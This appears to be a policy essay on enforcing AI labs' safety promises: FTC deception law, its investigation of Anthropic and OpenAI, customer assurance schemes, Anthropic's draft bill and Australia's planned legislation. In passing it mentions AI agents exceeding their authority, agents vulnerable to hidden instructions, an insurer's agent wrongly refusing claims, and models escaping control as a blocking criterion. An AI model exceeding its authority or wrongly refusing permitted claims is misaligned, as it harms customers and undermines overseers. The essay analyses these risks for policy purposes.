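Labs' safety promises are voluntary, but American law restricts misleading ones. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false safety claims that matter to customers. For a first offence, it can usually obtain an order but not a fine. Breaking that order can lead to a large penalty. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion over alleged breaches of an earlier privacy order.

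The FTC's investigation of the AI industry became public the day after the White House signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). The marketing material matters because investigators can compare it with what the companies knew. As of early November, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

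Even so, the investigation may already have made it riskier to break a promise. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. State prosecutors add to the pressure. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in mid-October. The suit alleges that ChatGPT harms minors, so consumer-protection law can reach more ordinary harms than the Accord does.

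Deception law has the unfortunate side effect of rewarding vagueness. A company takes much less legal risk by saying it "should" have robust controls than by saying "we test every model for 30 days," which can be proved wrong. AI Central notes that the Accord uses "should" throughout its 308 words. Prosecutors can do more with the specific claims in a system card or an advertisement.

Customers can ask for specific promises. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that buyers and insurers increasingly want independent evidence. It cites research in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust an AI tool more if an outside organisation had validated it. BSI, the British standards body, also cites this figure, and it sells such assessments. One of its new schemes tests a finished chatbot or summarising tool,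 including the customer's own data and prompts. This is much closer to what an insurer needs than a test of the model alone.

But buyers who say they would trust a tested product more may still buy an untested one. BSI also found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, which means many would not know what evidence to request. A bank that spends tens of millions with a lab can insist on seeing evidence. The members of America's AI Deployer Council could publish a model contract for smaller companies to copy, although an agreement among them to boycott a supplier could itself raise antitrust questions.

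Law would give the promises the most force, and several governments are moving toward legislation. Anthropic's draft bill would require tests, public reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and a federal judge would have to agree.

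Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises these limits and the possibility that labs would pay the evaluators. It quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, who said before the draft became public that regulation has to "actually change the incentives that companies face". The draft would change some of those incentives, since a lab could no longer avoid review by declining to volunteer. It would also override some state laws, so whether it strengthened the rules overall would depend on which laws it replaced.

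On 10 November, Australia's government announced that it would legislate for compulsory security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It has not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would start. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join with EU members and admit only models that have passed agreed tests. A lab would find it harder to ignore all these markets together than a single small one.

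### Severe risks and everyday errors

The case for shared standards is fairly good for severe risks. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a test for dangerous abilities is informative wherever the model is later used. A major incident also hurts all of these companies, which gives them the kind of common interest that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) possible. Shared warnings and tests are useful even without penalties, because a lab may not know about a danger that a rival has found.

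Voluntary shared standards probably reduce risk only modestly for now. The Accord has roughly the same sanctions as early Responsible Care, and labs are most likely to break a burdensome promise when the race is closest, which is also when the promise matters most. Gaps in membership are especially harmful. If five labs block a cyberattack technique and a sixth offers it to anyone, criminals will use the sixth. Voluntary standards would be considerably more useful with independent inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings, and it would be a mistake to delay either because the labs have signed an agreement.

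The standards hardly mention ordinary deployment harms, and the labs have little reason to add them. When an insurer's agent wrongly refuses a claim, usually nobody outside the insurer hears of it, and it doesn't embarrass the whole AI industry. Deployers may still benefit indirectly. For example, if labs compared how well their models resist hidden instructions, or how often their agents exceed their authority, competition might improve both, and our insurer's agent would become somewhat safer.

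The standards could also make ordinary harms worse by reassuring buyers too much. Suppose our insurer's managers read that their lab has passed its first independent audit and decide that employees need to review only half of the agent's refusals instead of all of them. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the files they see, the number of people wrongly refused each month would triple from 160 to 480, even if the audit was sound.
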